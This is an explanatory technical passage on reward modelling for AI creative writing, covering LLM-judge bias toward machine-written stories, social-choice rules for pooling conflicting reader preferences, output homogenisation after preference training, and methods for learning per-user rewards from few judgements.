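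The gap between the two benchmarks is much smaller when we compare the best prompted judge on each, which score 73% and 68.7%. The 53.9% figure is an average over many models, some of them weak. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

Ying and colleagues describe the pairs in WritingPreferenceBench as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840 (the medians, 962 and 792, are closer). Two of the standard reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out the mathematics model and the other model's doubtful English score raises the average only to about 55%, so the main result holds. The large differences between genres are less certain because some may be based on very few pairs. Chinese poetry scores of 18.2% and 81.8%, for example,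 are what a model would get from 2 or 9 correct answers out of 11.

### Judges that favour machine-written stories

A rubric's results also depend on the judge that applies it. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) reported that an LLM judge rated machine-written stories above human ones, while people saw little difference. The study took 100 stories from the WritingPrompts forum and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write another 100. Without knowing who wrote each one, 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as surprise, originality and overall creativity. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, did the same, with a written definition of each quality.

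| Average score | People: human stories | People: AI stories | LLM judge: human stories | LLM judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The judge favoured the AI stories on all 11 qualities, while people clearly favoured them on only two, authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail). The judge was not favouring its own family, because none of the five writers was a Llama model. It seems to rate machine prose highly in general, although Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference.

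The identical scores are an even bigger problem for training. The judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity, originality and four other qualities, and a story model can't learn anything from tied scores. Asking the judge to compare drafts in pairs might help, because it would have to pick one.

The judge's scores did vary among the human stories, but they correlated weakly with people's scores. The rank correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Part of this weakness comes from the human ratings, because each story received only about two, and an average of two opinions is noisy when tastes differ. The study also tested only one judge, which is already old, so the size of the bias may not carry over to newer models.

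The bias would do most harm where a developer mixes human and machine writing. A judge that scores machine prose higher would reward a story model for keeping its existing habits and losing any it had learned from human authors.

### Reward models that give reasons

Some reward models combine the two approaches by writing an analysis of the drafts before choosing one. The analysis resembles a rubric, but the model learns from people's choices which considerations should take priority. One such model, from Li and colleagues, matched screenwriters' choices 68.3% of the time.

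The reward model compares two continuations of a story, given the characters, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. The screenwriters had recorded which continuation they preferred but not why, so the team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse each pair twice, with the order of the continuations swapped. The team kept an analysis only if Gemini chose the screenwriter's preferred continuation both times, which happened for about 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs. The reward model first learned to imitate these analyses.

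The team then trained the reward model by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, together with new ones on which several language models agreed. The model wrote its own analyses and earned +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. To focus training on what the model had not yet mastered, the team multiplied the penalty for confident mistakes and the reward for hesitant correct answers by 1.5, and halved the reward for confident correct answers. The team then used the reward model to train a story model, whose work they rated above Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

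The model's explanations deserve less trust than its verdicts. Gemini could consistently justify the screenwriters' choice in only about a third of the pairs. The second stage then rewarded the model for naming the right winner, regardless of its analysis, so a sensible explanation may have little to do with why the model chose a draft. The added pairs also shift the reward towards preferences that language models share, which is a risk if those preferences favour machine-written prose.

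It isn't clear that models generally judge better when they write out their reasons. In Fein and colleagues' tests, doing so lowered a trained model's accuracy from 78% to 72%. Of the three reasoning reward models tested on WritingPreferenceBench, one reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. The paper's abstract gives the 81.8% as if it applied to all three. How the models learn to reason may matter. Fein and colleagues trained theirs to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, whereas Li and colleagues went on to reward correct verdicts.

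### When a rubric is enough

Rubrics work well for shared standards that people can already state, such as following the brief, keeping a character's name consistent or obeying a forum's rules. They can also work for less obvious qualities. On popular jokes, criteria such as "misdirection/reveal" captured about 85% of what the full model in CreativePreferences could predict, and correcting for spurious cues wiped out the full model's lead. (The sample left out jokes under 200 characters, so it says little about one-liners.)

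Written criteria are also the safer choice when judgements are scarce. In two CreativePreferences tasks about prize-winning answers to mathematics and programming questions, the researchers retrained the full model on smaller and smaller parts of the data. When trained on an eighth of the data, roughly 2,400 answers, the full model added nothing measurable to the criteria. Fiction may need a different amount of data, but a developer with a few hundred votes should probably start by writing criteria.

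With tens of thousands of judgements to train on, a trained model judges stories better than a written rubric. A developer can check whether they have enough data by fitting both to the same judgements and testing them on choices left out of the fitting, after removing the influence of length, timing and layout. If the trained model does no better, the rubric is preferable because people can inspect and correct it.

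In fiction, a rubric mostly misses voice, rhythm, subtext and ambiguity, and using it to select drafts makes the loss worse. Spangher and colleagues used each predictor to pick the top-scoring draft from a set. The full model's pick ranked at about the 70th percentile on the criteria, but the criteria's pick ranked at only about the 60th percentile on the full model. The story that best meets the criteria is often less likeable, even though stories that readers would like usually meet the criteria reasonably well. The team did not train a story model on either signal, which would push much harder in the same direction.

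## Combining conflicting preferences into one training target

The people whose choices are used to train a reward model often disagree about which of two drafts is better, but the model still gives each draft a single score. Training therefore combines their preferences by some rule, even if the developer never chose one.

### One story, three drafts

Suppose a model has written three drafts of the lighthouse story: a spare one, an ornate one and one in between. A hundred readers would value them as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10:

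| | Spare | Middle | Ornate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 readers | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 40 readers | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 4 |

If everyone has to get the same draft, the middle one gives the highest average value, although it is nobody's favourite. If each reader gets their own favourite, the average is 10. Sharing one draft therefore lowers these readers' average by at least 3 points.

Developers see only which drafts readers pick, not these values. If every reader always picks the draft they value more, and all pairs are compared equally often, the spare draft beats each of the others by 60 to 40. The middle draft beats the ornate one by the same margin, because the 60 readers who like spare prose put the ornate draft last. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes gives scores of about 0.27 for the spare draft, 0 for the middle one and −0.27 for the ornate one. The pooled reward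 ranks the spare draft first, which lowers the average value from 7 to 6 and leaves 40 readers with a draft they consider worthless.

Training amplifies these small differences. The parameter τ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. With τ = 0.1, a fully trained model that started out equally likely to write each draft writes the spare one 93% of the time, the middle one 6% and the ornate one 0.4%.

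A pick shows which draft a reader prefers but not by how much. If every reader valued the middle draft at 5 instead of 7, no vote would change, but the spare draft would have the highest average value. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when readers always pick the draft they value more, no method that uses only their picks is guaranteed to rank drafts by average value, even with unlimited data.

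### The voting rule inside the formula

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the Bradley–Terry model's fitted scores rank drafts in the same order as their Borda counts. A draft's Borda count is the average chance that a reader prefers it to another draft in the pool. In the example, the counts are 0.6 for the spare draft, 0.5 for the middle one and 0.4 for the ornate one.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats reward learning as a kind of voting, gives a short proof that ranking drafts by fitted score matches ranking them by average win rate. If the model's predicted win rate for the spare draft, averaged over its rivals, is too low, raising the draft's score improves the fit; if it is too high, lowering the score does. At the best fit, the predicted average must therefore equal the real one. Here the model predicts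 that the spare draft will win 57% of the time against the middle draft and 63% against the ornate one, which averages to the true 60%. A higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate, so the two rankings must match.

The theorem assumes unlimited picks, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each draft any score. It also adds a small penalty to keep the scores finite. Real reward models meet none of the three assumptions exactly, and some of the differences matter.

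The choice of drafts to compare can decide the winner. Suppose the pool also contains a copy of the middle draft with a few clumsy sentences, which every reader finds slightly worse than the original. The middle draft now wins all its comparisons with the copy, so its Borda count rises to 0.67 and overtakes the spare draft's, which stays at 0.6. If the pool instead contains two slightly worse copies of the ornate draft, the ornate draft wins with 0.7, although it has the lowest average value and loses to both of the other original drafts. This could easily happen, because language models often produce many variations on one idea. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to drafts with many near neighbours, but the developer must decide how to measure the similarity of two stories.

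A reward model's scores are also linked, because the same parameters produce all of them. The survey reports a proof that a reward model based on a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one draft below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This could not happen if each draft's score could be set independently.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting a model. In the example, this would turn three 60–40 splits into three unanimous preferences and remove the 40 readers in the minority from the data.

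Borda counts and average values rank drafts in the same order, under mild conditions, if readers' values for each draft scatter around that draft's average in the same way, independently from draft to draft. That is a reasonable assumption for random error, but not for works that divide people, because readers then disagree much more about some drafts than others. Here, readers differ by 10 points on the spare draft and not at all on the middle one.

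Critics of the Borda count have long complained that it favours bland options, since an option can win by being everyone's second choice. The opposite happened in the original example, but *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a case that fits the complaint. Three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red has the highest Borda count, although a majority likes blue best. Without green, blue would win. Whether pooling favours compromise therefore depends heavily on which other options are included.

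### How much pooling can cost

Theorists measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average value and the average value a rule delivers. In the three-draft example, the ratio is 7/6, or 1.17, if everyone must share one draft. It can be much larger for other groups of readers. If 51 readers value one draft at 0.01 and the other at 0, while 49 value the first at 0 and the second at 1, the vote picks the first draft and delivers about a hundredth of the achievable value. When readers never make mistakes, the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit.

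Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, found that mistakes can help. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that each reader follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

P(reader picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(value of A − value of B))

The parameter β describes how reliably readers pick what they value more. With unlimited data and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the Borda count's distortion is then at most

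((β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β))²

The same expression without the square is the best guarantee that any rule can offer when each reader makes one comparison.

| β | Chance of picking a draft worth 1 over a draft worth 0 | Borda count: distortion at most | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.72 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 25.0 | 5.0 |

The option that the pooled reward scores highest is therefore guaranteed to have at least 58% of the best option's value at β = 2, but only 4% at β = 10.

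Pooling is safer when readers are unreliable, because they make more mistakes when they care less, and their error rate therefore reflects how strong their preferences are. The example shows this if we divide its values by ten. At β = 10, the spare draft still has the highest Borda count. At β = 2, the 60 readers pick the spare draft over the middle one only 65% of the time, because they value the two almost equally. The other 40 have a stronger preference and pick the middle draft 80% of the time. Overall, the middle draft wins 53% of these comparisons and has the highest Borda count. This works only if errors become rarer as the stakes rise, which may not be true of errors caused by misclicks or boredom.

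The guarantees get worse once training has to keep the story model close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues showed that the distortion of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback can then grow exponentially with β. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion in their analysis. If the two drafts in a pair are not chosen independently, the distortion may have no upper limit.

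The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the drafts people compare and the drafts the model writes. Suppose the story model is likely to write only drafts A and B, but most comparisons involve a draft C that it almost never produces. Those comparisons mostly determine the Bradley–Terry fit, which can then get the order of A and B wrong, even though that is the only order that matters. It is still unknown whether such large losses can occur when people compare the same kinds of drafts that the model writes, which is a reason to collect judgements on the model's own output.

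The researchers constructed these cases to be as bad as possible, so they are little help in estimating the usual loss. But they also apply beyond training. Arena's leaderboards pool votes in the same way, so the top model on its creative-writing board isn't necessarily the one that satisfies its visitors most on average.

### Other rules for the same readers

A developer can replace the Borda count with another rule. The table shows what each rule would produce in the example if it had all the information it needs.

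| Rule | What readers get | Average for the 60 | Average for the 40 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (pooled reward) | Spare | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Maximal lottery | Spare | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Highest average value | Middle | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Protect the worst-off group | Middle | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Distribution of scores, used cautiously | Middle | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Random mix in proportion to group size | Spare 60%, ornate 40% | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
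| A separate reward for each group | Spare or ornate | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A **maximal lottery** assigns each draft a probability so that no other assignment would beat it in votes on average. Nash learning from human feedback approximates this by training a model against versions of itself until no version's drafts win more than half of the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee in the table of distortions, even when the model must stay close to its starting point.

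Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain that a maximal lottery gives a probability of one to a draft that beats every rival by majority vote. It therefore does not divide the output among groups in the example: everyone gets the spare draft, and the 40 readers get nothing they like. The lottery mixes drafts only when there is no overall winner. Suppose readers split evenly among three rankings, listed from best to worst: spare, middle, ornate; middle, ornate, spare; and ornate, spare, middle. Each draft then beats one rival and loses to the other, both by two to one, so the lottery gives each draft a probability of one third.

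The method needs only win rates, but it needs them for every pair of drafts. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (October 2026) explains why this takes more data than a reward model does. A hundred drafts form 4,950 pairs, and an unrestricted preference model has to learn each pair separately. A reward model needs only one score per draft and can use all of that draft's comparisons to estimate it. The paper argues that the errors from learning pairs separately can make unrestricted preference models easier to exploit in training.

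**Protecting the worst-off group.** This rule maximizes the value to the least satisfied group. Here it selects the middle draft, which gives both groups 7, because no mixture of drafts can give the worse-off group more. Compared with the pooled reward, the 60 readers lose 3 points each and the 40 gain 7 each.

The rule can be expensive. If the middle draft were worth only 2 to everyone, the rule would still prefer it to either of the other drafts, although the spare draft has an average of 6. (Writing the spare and ornate drafts half the time each would do better, with an average of 5 for both groups.)

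Combining conflicting preferences also requires knowing how strongly readers feel, on the same scale for everyone, and which preferences tend to occur in the same reader. One comparison per reader can't provide this information, but Halpern and colleagues report that two can be enough to recover the different types of reader if preferences have a sufficiently simple structure.

**Separate rewards for clusters.** If the developer can sort readers into the two groups and train a reward for each, everyone gets a 10. With more clusters, each reward fits its members better but is trained on fewer judgements. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this trade-off.

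The developer also has to know which cluster a new reader belongs to. A reader put in the wrong cluster gets a 0, so the developer has to sort readers correctly more than 70% of the time to do better than giving everyone the middle draft. People whose tastes fit none of the clusters are also disappointed. Methods that learn a reward for each user try to serve them too.

Halpern and colleagues avoid the sorting problem with a small set of reward models that together reproduce the population's split votes, without assigning anyone to a group. A developer could use these models to write drafts at random, 60% spare and 40% ornate. That preserves variety, but the average falls to 5.2 because many readers get the draft meant for somebody else. At least for short works, it is better to show both drafts and let the reader choose. Everyone then gets a 10, but has to look at two drafts, which is little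 extra work for a poem or a logo and a lot for a novel.

**A distribution of scores.** *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects that a pooled reward cannot distinguish agreement from an even split. Strictly, only indifference produces the same pooled reward as an even split.

Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by training a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each draft. If the model learned the readers' true values, it would give the spare draft a 60% chance of a 10 and a 40% chance of a 0, and the middle draft a 100% chance of a 7. A cautious developer could then rank drafts by a score near the bottom of each range, which favours the middle draft and disappoints anyone who likes daring work. This ranking also can't guarantee that the chosen draft is good, because the votes would be the same if the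 middle draft were worth only 1 to everyone.

The researchers tested the method on pairs of chatbot replies. People had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but the reward model had no information about which criterion applied. In one version of the method, the text of the reply explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and 53% on the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the method detected the conflict. On prompts designed to elicit harm, a standard reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one 25.1% of the time. Ranking replies cautiously reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

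The same measure could show a developer which stories divide readers. But it would not separate taste from error, because readers' random mistakes widen the range of scores just as differences in taste do.

### Readers who vote tactically

Readers who know that the system pools their votes may benefit from misreporting their preferences. Suppose the 40 readers who like ornate prose pretend to prefer the middle draft to the ornate one. The middle draft then wins all its comparisons with the ornate draft, and its Borda count rises from 0.5 to 0.7, ahead of the spare draft's 0.6. The 40 readers get a draft worth 7 to them instead of 0.

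The other group, which is the majority, might try to prevent this by pretending to like the middle draft least. If the 40 readers then vote honestly after all, every voter ranks the ornate draft above the middle one, and the ornate draft wins with a Borda count of 0.7, even though the majority likes it least.

If developers instead asked readers for values and averaged them, the 60 readers could manipulate the result by rating the middle draft at 0, which would get them the spare one. A maximal lottery would resist the minority's tactic, because the spare draft would beat both rivals whatever the 40 readers reported. If a reader's judgements affect only that reader's own drafts, the reader has no reason to lie because there is nobody to outvote.

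It is unclear how much tactical voting happens in practice. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider it less of a concern for reward models than for elections, because there are so many possible outputs and the result is a scoring rule rather than a winner. An annotator who judges a few hundred pairs can hardly predict how one false answer would affect stories not yet written. But users can vote tactically without such precise predictions. A group that dislikes a style could vote against it wherever they see it, and users can easily pretend to have a stronger or simpler preference than they really do.

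Researchers have begun to design defences against misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, and approximately strategyproof if the possible gain is small. Park and colleagues propose a payment scheme in which annotators use a set of probabilities to state how much they like each answer. The scheme sets costs that make honesty each annotator's best strategy. It assumes that annotators want low costs and a combined result close to their own opinion, so it would suit paid annotators much better than ordinary users who click on the story they like.

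### Preferences that no single score can represent

Better reward models will not remove the conflict. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a reward model's avoidable error in predicting pooled votes has exactly two parts. The first is the information lost because the model cannot tell certain drafts apart. The second is the failure of any single score to reproduce the votes on drafts the model can tell apart. A more detailed representation of the text reduces the first part but can increase the second.

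One example of conflicting preferences is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds win rate requires a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three differences would have to add up to 2.08. But the differences must add up to zero because the cycle starts and ends at A's score, so no set of scores can fit. A cruder reward model that could not distinguish A from C would not capture the competition between them, and would make a different error instead.

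Scores can fail to match people's preferences even when those preferences don't form a cycle. In the three-draft example, every margin is 60 to 40, but the scores imply 57% for the two neighbouring pairs and 63% for the spare draft against the ornate one. Any scoring that puts the middle draft between the other two implies a larger margin for the spare and ornate pair than for either neighbouring pair.

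Dong and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they gave the reward more dimensions for describing each item, the first kind of error fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The best number depended on the dataset, so the results don't support making reward models cruder in general. But they do suggest that poor accuracy on creative work may have a cause that neither more votes nor a larger model would fix.

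Perfect prediction would not help the minority either, because a model that reproduced all three 60–40 splits exactly would still rank the spare draft above the other two. Most of the loss in the example comes from giving everyone the same draft.

### Whether pooling makes creative work more uniform

If training on pooled preferences pushes a model towards one preferred draft per request, its output should become more uniform. Creative AI has a reputation for sameness, but several stages of training could be responsible.

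The most relevant evidence comes from *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which four successive versions of the language model OLMo 32B continued human short stories. Of these stories, 3,023 came from *The New Yorker*, 230 were written for workshops and 100 came from a public website. The versions were the base model, trained only to predict text, and the same model after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For the *New Yorker* stories, the researchers measured how much the writing style varied from story to story and among five continuations of the same opening.

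| Version | Variation between stories (human writers = 1) | Variation for the same opening (base model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.03 | 1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.49 | about 0.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.52 | about 0.4 |

Most of the drop in variation between stories came before the model was trained on any preferences. The comparison with the base model isn't quite fair, because the base model received only the opening, while the later versions were also instructed to continue it. Among stories with the same opening, though, preference optimisation accounted for most of the loss, as we would expect from the three-draft example.

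Other measures showed the same pattern. Subjects shifted more evenly from sentence to sentence, and conflict appeared in about 7.5% of sentences, compared with roughly 20% in the human stories. The final model also wrote in nearly the same style whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or one from the website. All the measurements were automatic, and no readers judged whether the stories felt flatter.

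Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the similarity of model answers to an earlier stage of training. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from four models in two families, and found that the answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning. Later training made them only a little more so. They also tested base models on metaphors. Llama 3.1 8B compared time to various things, from a rubber band to a worm, when the prompt just began a metaphor about time, but 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river when the prompt opened in the style of a cheerful assistant.

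Changing the training examples had little effect on such favourites. The team fine-tuned the model on a small dataset that described time as a sandwich, but 48% of the model's metaphors for time still compared it to a river. The model adopted an unlikely image only after five to seven repetitions. These tests covered five topics and very short texts, so the results may not apply to plots or characters. They do show that a model can have strong favourites before it is trained on preferences.

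*The Alignment Tax* (2026) calls preference optimisation the main driver of less varied answers, but its evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The study took ten answers to each of 200 questions from three versions of a small model and grouped similar answers together. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and to 8.01 after preference optimisation, so the two stages contributed about equally. The paper bases its conclusion on the share of questions with only one group of answers, which rose from 1.5% to 4.0%, or only from three questions to eight. The preferences also came from GPT-4 rather than people, and the questions were not creative requests.

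The training stage that reduces diversity most probably differs between models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some model families lose most of their diversity in supervised fine-tuning and others in preference optimisation. In its own experiments, fine-tuning could also increase diversity when a model started out too uniform.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. The OLMo base model's style varied six times as much as human authors' style, which suggests instability rather than imagination. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a finding that, among high-quality outputs, preference-trained models keep more diversity than others.

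Where preference training reduces variety, pooling different tastes may not be the reason. Li and colleagues cite evidence that annotators systematically prefer familiar text, and that the names, settings and professions that keep recurring in AI stories come from preference data. If each reader tends to prefer familiar text, a personal reward would learn the same preference. None of these studies isolated the effect of pooling, which would require training the same story model on the same readers' judgements, once pooled and once separately, and comparing the variety of the results.

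Variety also doesn't guarantee satisfaction. A model that wrote each of the three drafts a third of the time would be as varied as possible, but readers' average satisfaction would be only 5.7, lower than if it always wrote the spare draft. Variety helps readers when they can choose between drafts, or when the system can match drafts to their tastes.

### When one target is the right one

A shared target makes the best use of scarce data. The trained model in CreativePreferences gained about 0.03 on the forum stories with each doubling of the data, so splitting those votes equally between two clusters and training a completely separate model on each half would lower each model's score by about that much. The split would have to capture real differences in taste to make up for that loss. With a thousand clusters, each model would have fewer than a hundred stories to learn from.

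The case for a single reward is strongest for shared standards such as legible text, where personalizing the reward adds nothing. A developer can keep one reward for these standards and add group or personal rewards only for qualities on which people's tastes consistently differ over time.

Many creative works also need a single version because they are made for an audience rather than one user. A company's home page, a poster or a film has to work for people with different tastes, and the person who asks for it may not be typical of the people who will see it. Training only on that person's taste could serve the audience badly.

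The right rule for combining the audience's preferences depends on whether its members can decline a story. If people buy only stories they value at 8 or more, the spare draft sells 60 copies and the middle one sells none, so a publisher should prefer the spare draft even though 40 readers dislike it. A teacher choosing one story for a whole class should probably prefer the middle draft, because the students can't opt out. A pooled reward trained on these readers' votes would favor the spare draft for both the publisher and the teacher.

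## Learning a reward for each user from a few judgements

Reading and comparing two 1,000-word drafts takes about eight minutes, so thirty comparisons take four hours. Most users of a story-writing system will make fewer than thirty. People leave few judgements even in chat, where replies are short. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from real people's conversations with chatbots. The median user has 7 preference pairs in one of its two datasets and 22 in the other, and those 22 come from only about five conversations.

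A few judgements from one user are far too few to train a reward model on their own. A personal reward has to be learned mostly from other people's judgements, with the user's own used only to learn how that user differs. Methods vary mainly in whether they store a few weights, an embedding, or a written profile for each user.

### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, define a user's reward as a weighted sum:

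reward for this user = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

A language model computes the features from the request and the draft in the same way for everyone, and only the weights differ between users. The developer needs preference pairs from many people, with an anonymous ID for whoever made each pick. Training adjusts the features and everyone's weights together, applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each person's own scores. Nobody has to name the features, because training finds the ones that best explain the picks. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights by logistic regression, which is a small and well-understood problem.

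Suppose two of the learned features measure how spare and how surprising a draft is. After a new reader makes three picks, the model fits that reader's feature weights to make those picks as probable as possible, with a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights.

| Pick | Difference in spareness (chosen − rejected) | Difference in surprise | Weight on spareness afterwards | Weight on surprise afterwards |
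|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Spare and surprising over ornate and predictable | +1 | +1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2. The same, for another request | +1 | +1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 3. Spare and predictable over ornate and surprising | +1 | −1 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

The first two picks raise both weights equally, because the chosen draft was both sparer and more surprising, and either quality could have been the reason. The third pick separates the two weights, and a misclick on that pair would have swapped them.

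The penalty amounts to assuming that readers' weights scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On that assumption, this reader has a more than 85% chance of liking spareness but only about a 60% chance of liking surprise. If the drafts in each pair were equally warm, the picks give no information about warmth. They also don't show how strongly the reader prefers spareness. Without the penalty, the weight on spareness would grow without limit, because a larger weight always makes these three picks more probable.

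Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a chatbot's reply, such as its length and its number of adverbs. After ten picks from a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other picks. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten picks in a prompt, did no better than chance. The test suits the method unusually well, because the simulated users never made mistakes and their preferences really were weighted sums. In a second test, existing reward models supplied the picks in place of users. With 50 picks from each, the method matched or beat a pooled reward in most cases.

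The researchers also tried fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary pooled reward model, but this did no better than the pooled reward. A developer who discards the IDs therefore can't easily add personalisation later. According to the paper's theory, it is better to collect judgements from many people than to collect many from each person. With a fixed number of people, some error remains however many judgements each one gives, because those people may not represent future users. But each person must give several judgements, since a single one can't show which preferences go together.

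*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each user as a mixture of a few prototype tastes. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so a handful of picks is enough to place a new user, unless their taste lies outside the range of the prototypes. One version scores a draft by its distance from the user's ideal point, so it can easily represent a reader who likes moderately spare prose, whereas a positive weight on spareness always favours the sparer draft. On summaries of Reddit posts, PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' picks after ten picks from each, compared with 55.4% for a model trained by ordinary direct preference optimisation. But these users were also simulated, and they differed only in whether they preferred long or short summaries.

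Users can't easily read or correct weights on unnamed features, but with named ones like Marco and colleagues' 17 textual features, a user could understand "prefers shorter sentences" and change it. However, a model built on such features misses any quality that nobody chose to measure.

### An embedding for each user

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, make the story model itself depend on the user. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers before processing it. Their method puts a few extra lists, the user embedding, in front of the request. Training adjusts the embedding and the model together, using a personalised form of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

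margin(u) = τ × [ln(p(A | u) / p₀(A)) − ln(p(B | u) / p₀(B))]

loss = −α × ln σ(margin(user)) − (1 − α) × ln σ(margin(generic))

A is the draft the user picked and B is the one they rejected. p(A | u) is the probability that the model writes A when given embedding u, and p₀(A) is the probability that the starting model writes it. As before, τ sets how strongly the loss penalises moving away from the starting model. σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the margin instead of the difference in scores. The first part of the loss trains the model with the user's own embedding. The second uses the same pick but replaces that embedding with a generic one shared by all users. With α at 0.5, the two parts count equally.

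The simplest user embedding is the generic one plus a personal offset. In one of the tests, an embedding takes the place of ten words and contains 40,960 numbers, far more than thirty picks can determine. The alternative is a mixture:

user embedding = w₁ × component₁ + … + w_K × component_K

All users share the K components, so with K = 10 each user needs only ten weights.

The researchers first tested the method on Reddit summaries with ten annotators, assigning seven a preference for longer summaries and three a preference for shorter ones. For those three, the trained model wrote nothing. The researchers count this as a success, because the best length for someone who always picks the shorter summary is zero. But a reader who always picks the sparer draft still wants a story, and their choices alone don't show when a draft becomes too short.

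In the second test, GPT-4 played six users with different preferences and also judged the results. Personalised DPO beat ordinary DPO in 91% of comparisons on average. The third test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies. GPT-4o, playing the users, preferred personalised DPO in 62–66% of comparisons, depending on the version. The margin is less impressive than it looks. There were only 76 comparisons, and a tie counted as a win for both models, so two equally good models could each score above 50%. *PRISM-X* (2026) later tested a personalised model on 530 of the original participants.

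A new user gets the generic embedding, so the model behaves much like ordinary DPO. In Chen and colleagues' test on summaries, personalised DPO predicted 91.0% of the picks of users in its training data but only 55.3% of new users' picks, about the same as ordinary DPO. Variational preference learning (VPL) avoids this problem with an encoder, a network that turns a new user's picks into an embedding without further training.

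Users can't read an embedding. Personalised DPO can also take a written description of the user, which the user could edit, but editing it doesn't change the learned embedding.

### A written profile

In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), an LLM judge takes the role of a literary magazine's fiction editor and compares stories. The editor values restraint and concrete images, dislikes melodrama, and gives no credit for extra length. The researchers wrote this profile themselves, but a language model can also infer one from a user's past choices.

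SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues' method, does this in three steps:

1. A language model looks at some of the user's preference pairs without knowing anything about the user. For each pair, it guesses which output they preferred and explains why. The method discards the wrong guesses. It makes ten attempts with different pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other picks by the same user.
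2. The model turns those explanations into a short profile, called a persona.
3. With the persona in hand, the model repeats the first step to find the past picks that are most useful as examples. The judge then receives the persona and the examples along with each new pair.

Checking explanations against other picks is sensible, but the check is weak when there are few of them. If the method holds back only three picks, random guesses will get all three right one time in eight. With ten independent sets of guesses, there is a 74% chance that at least one set will get all three right.

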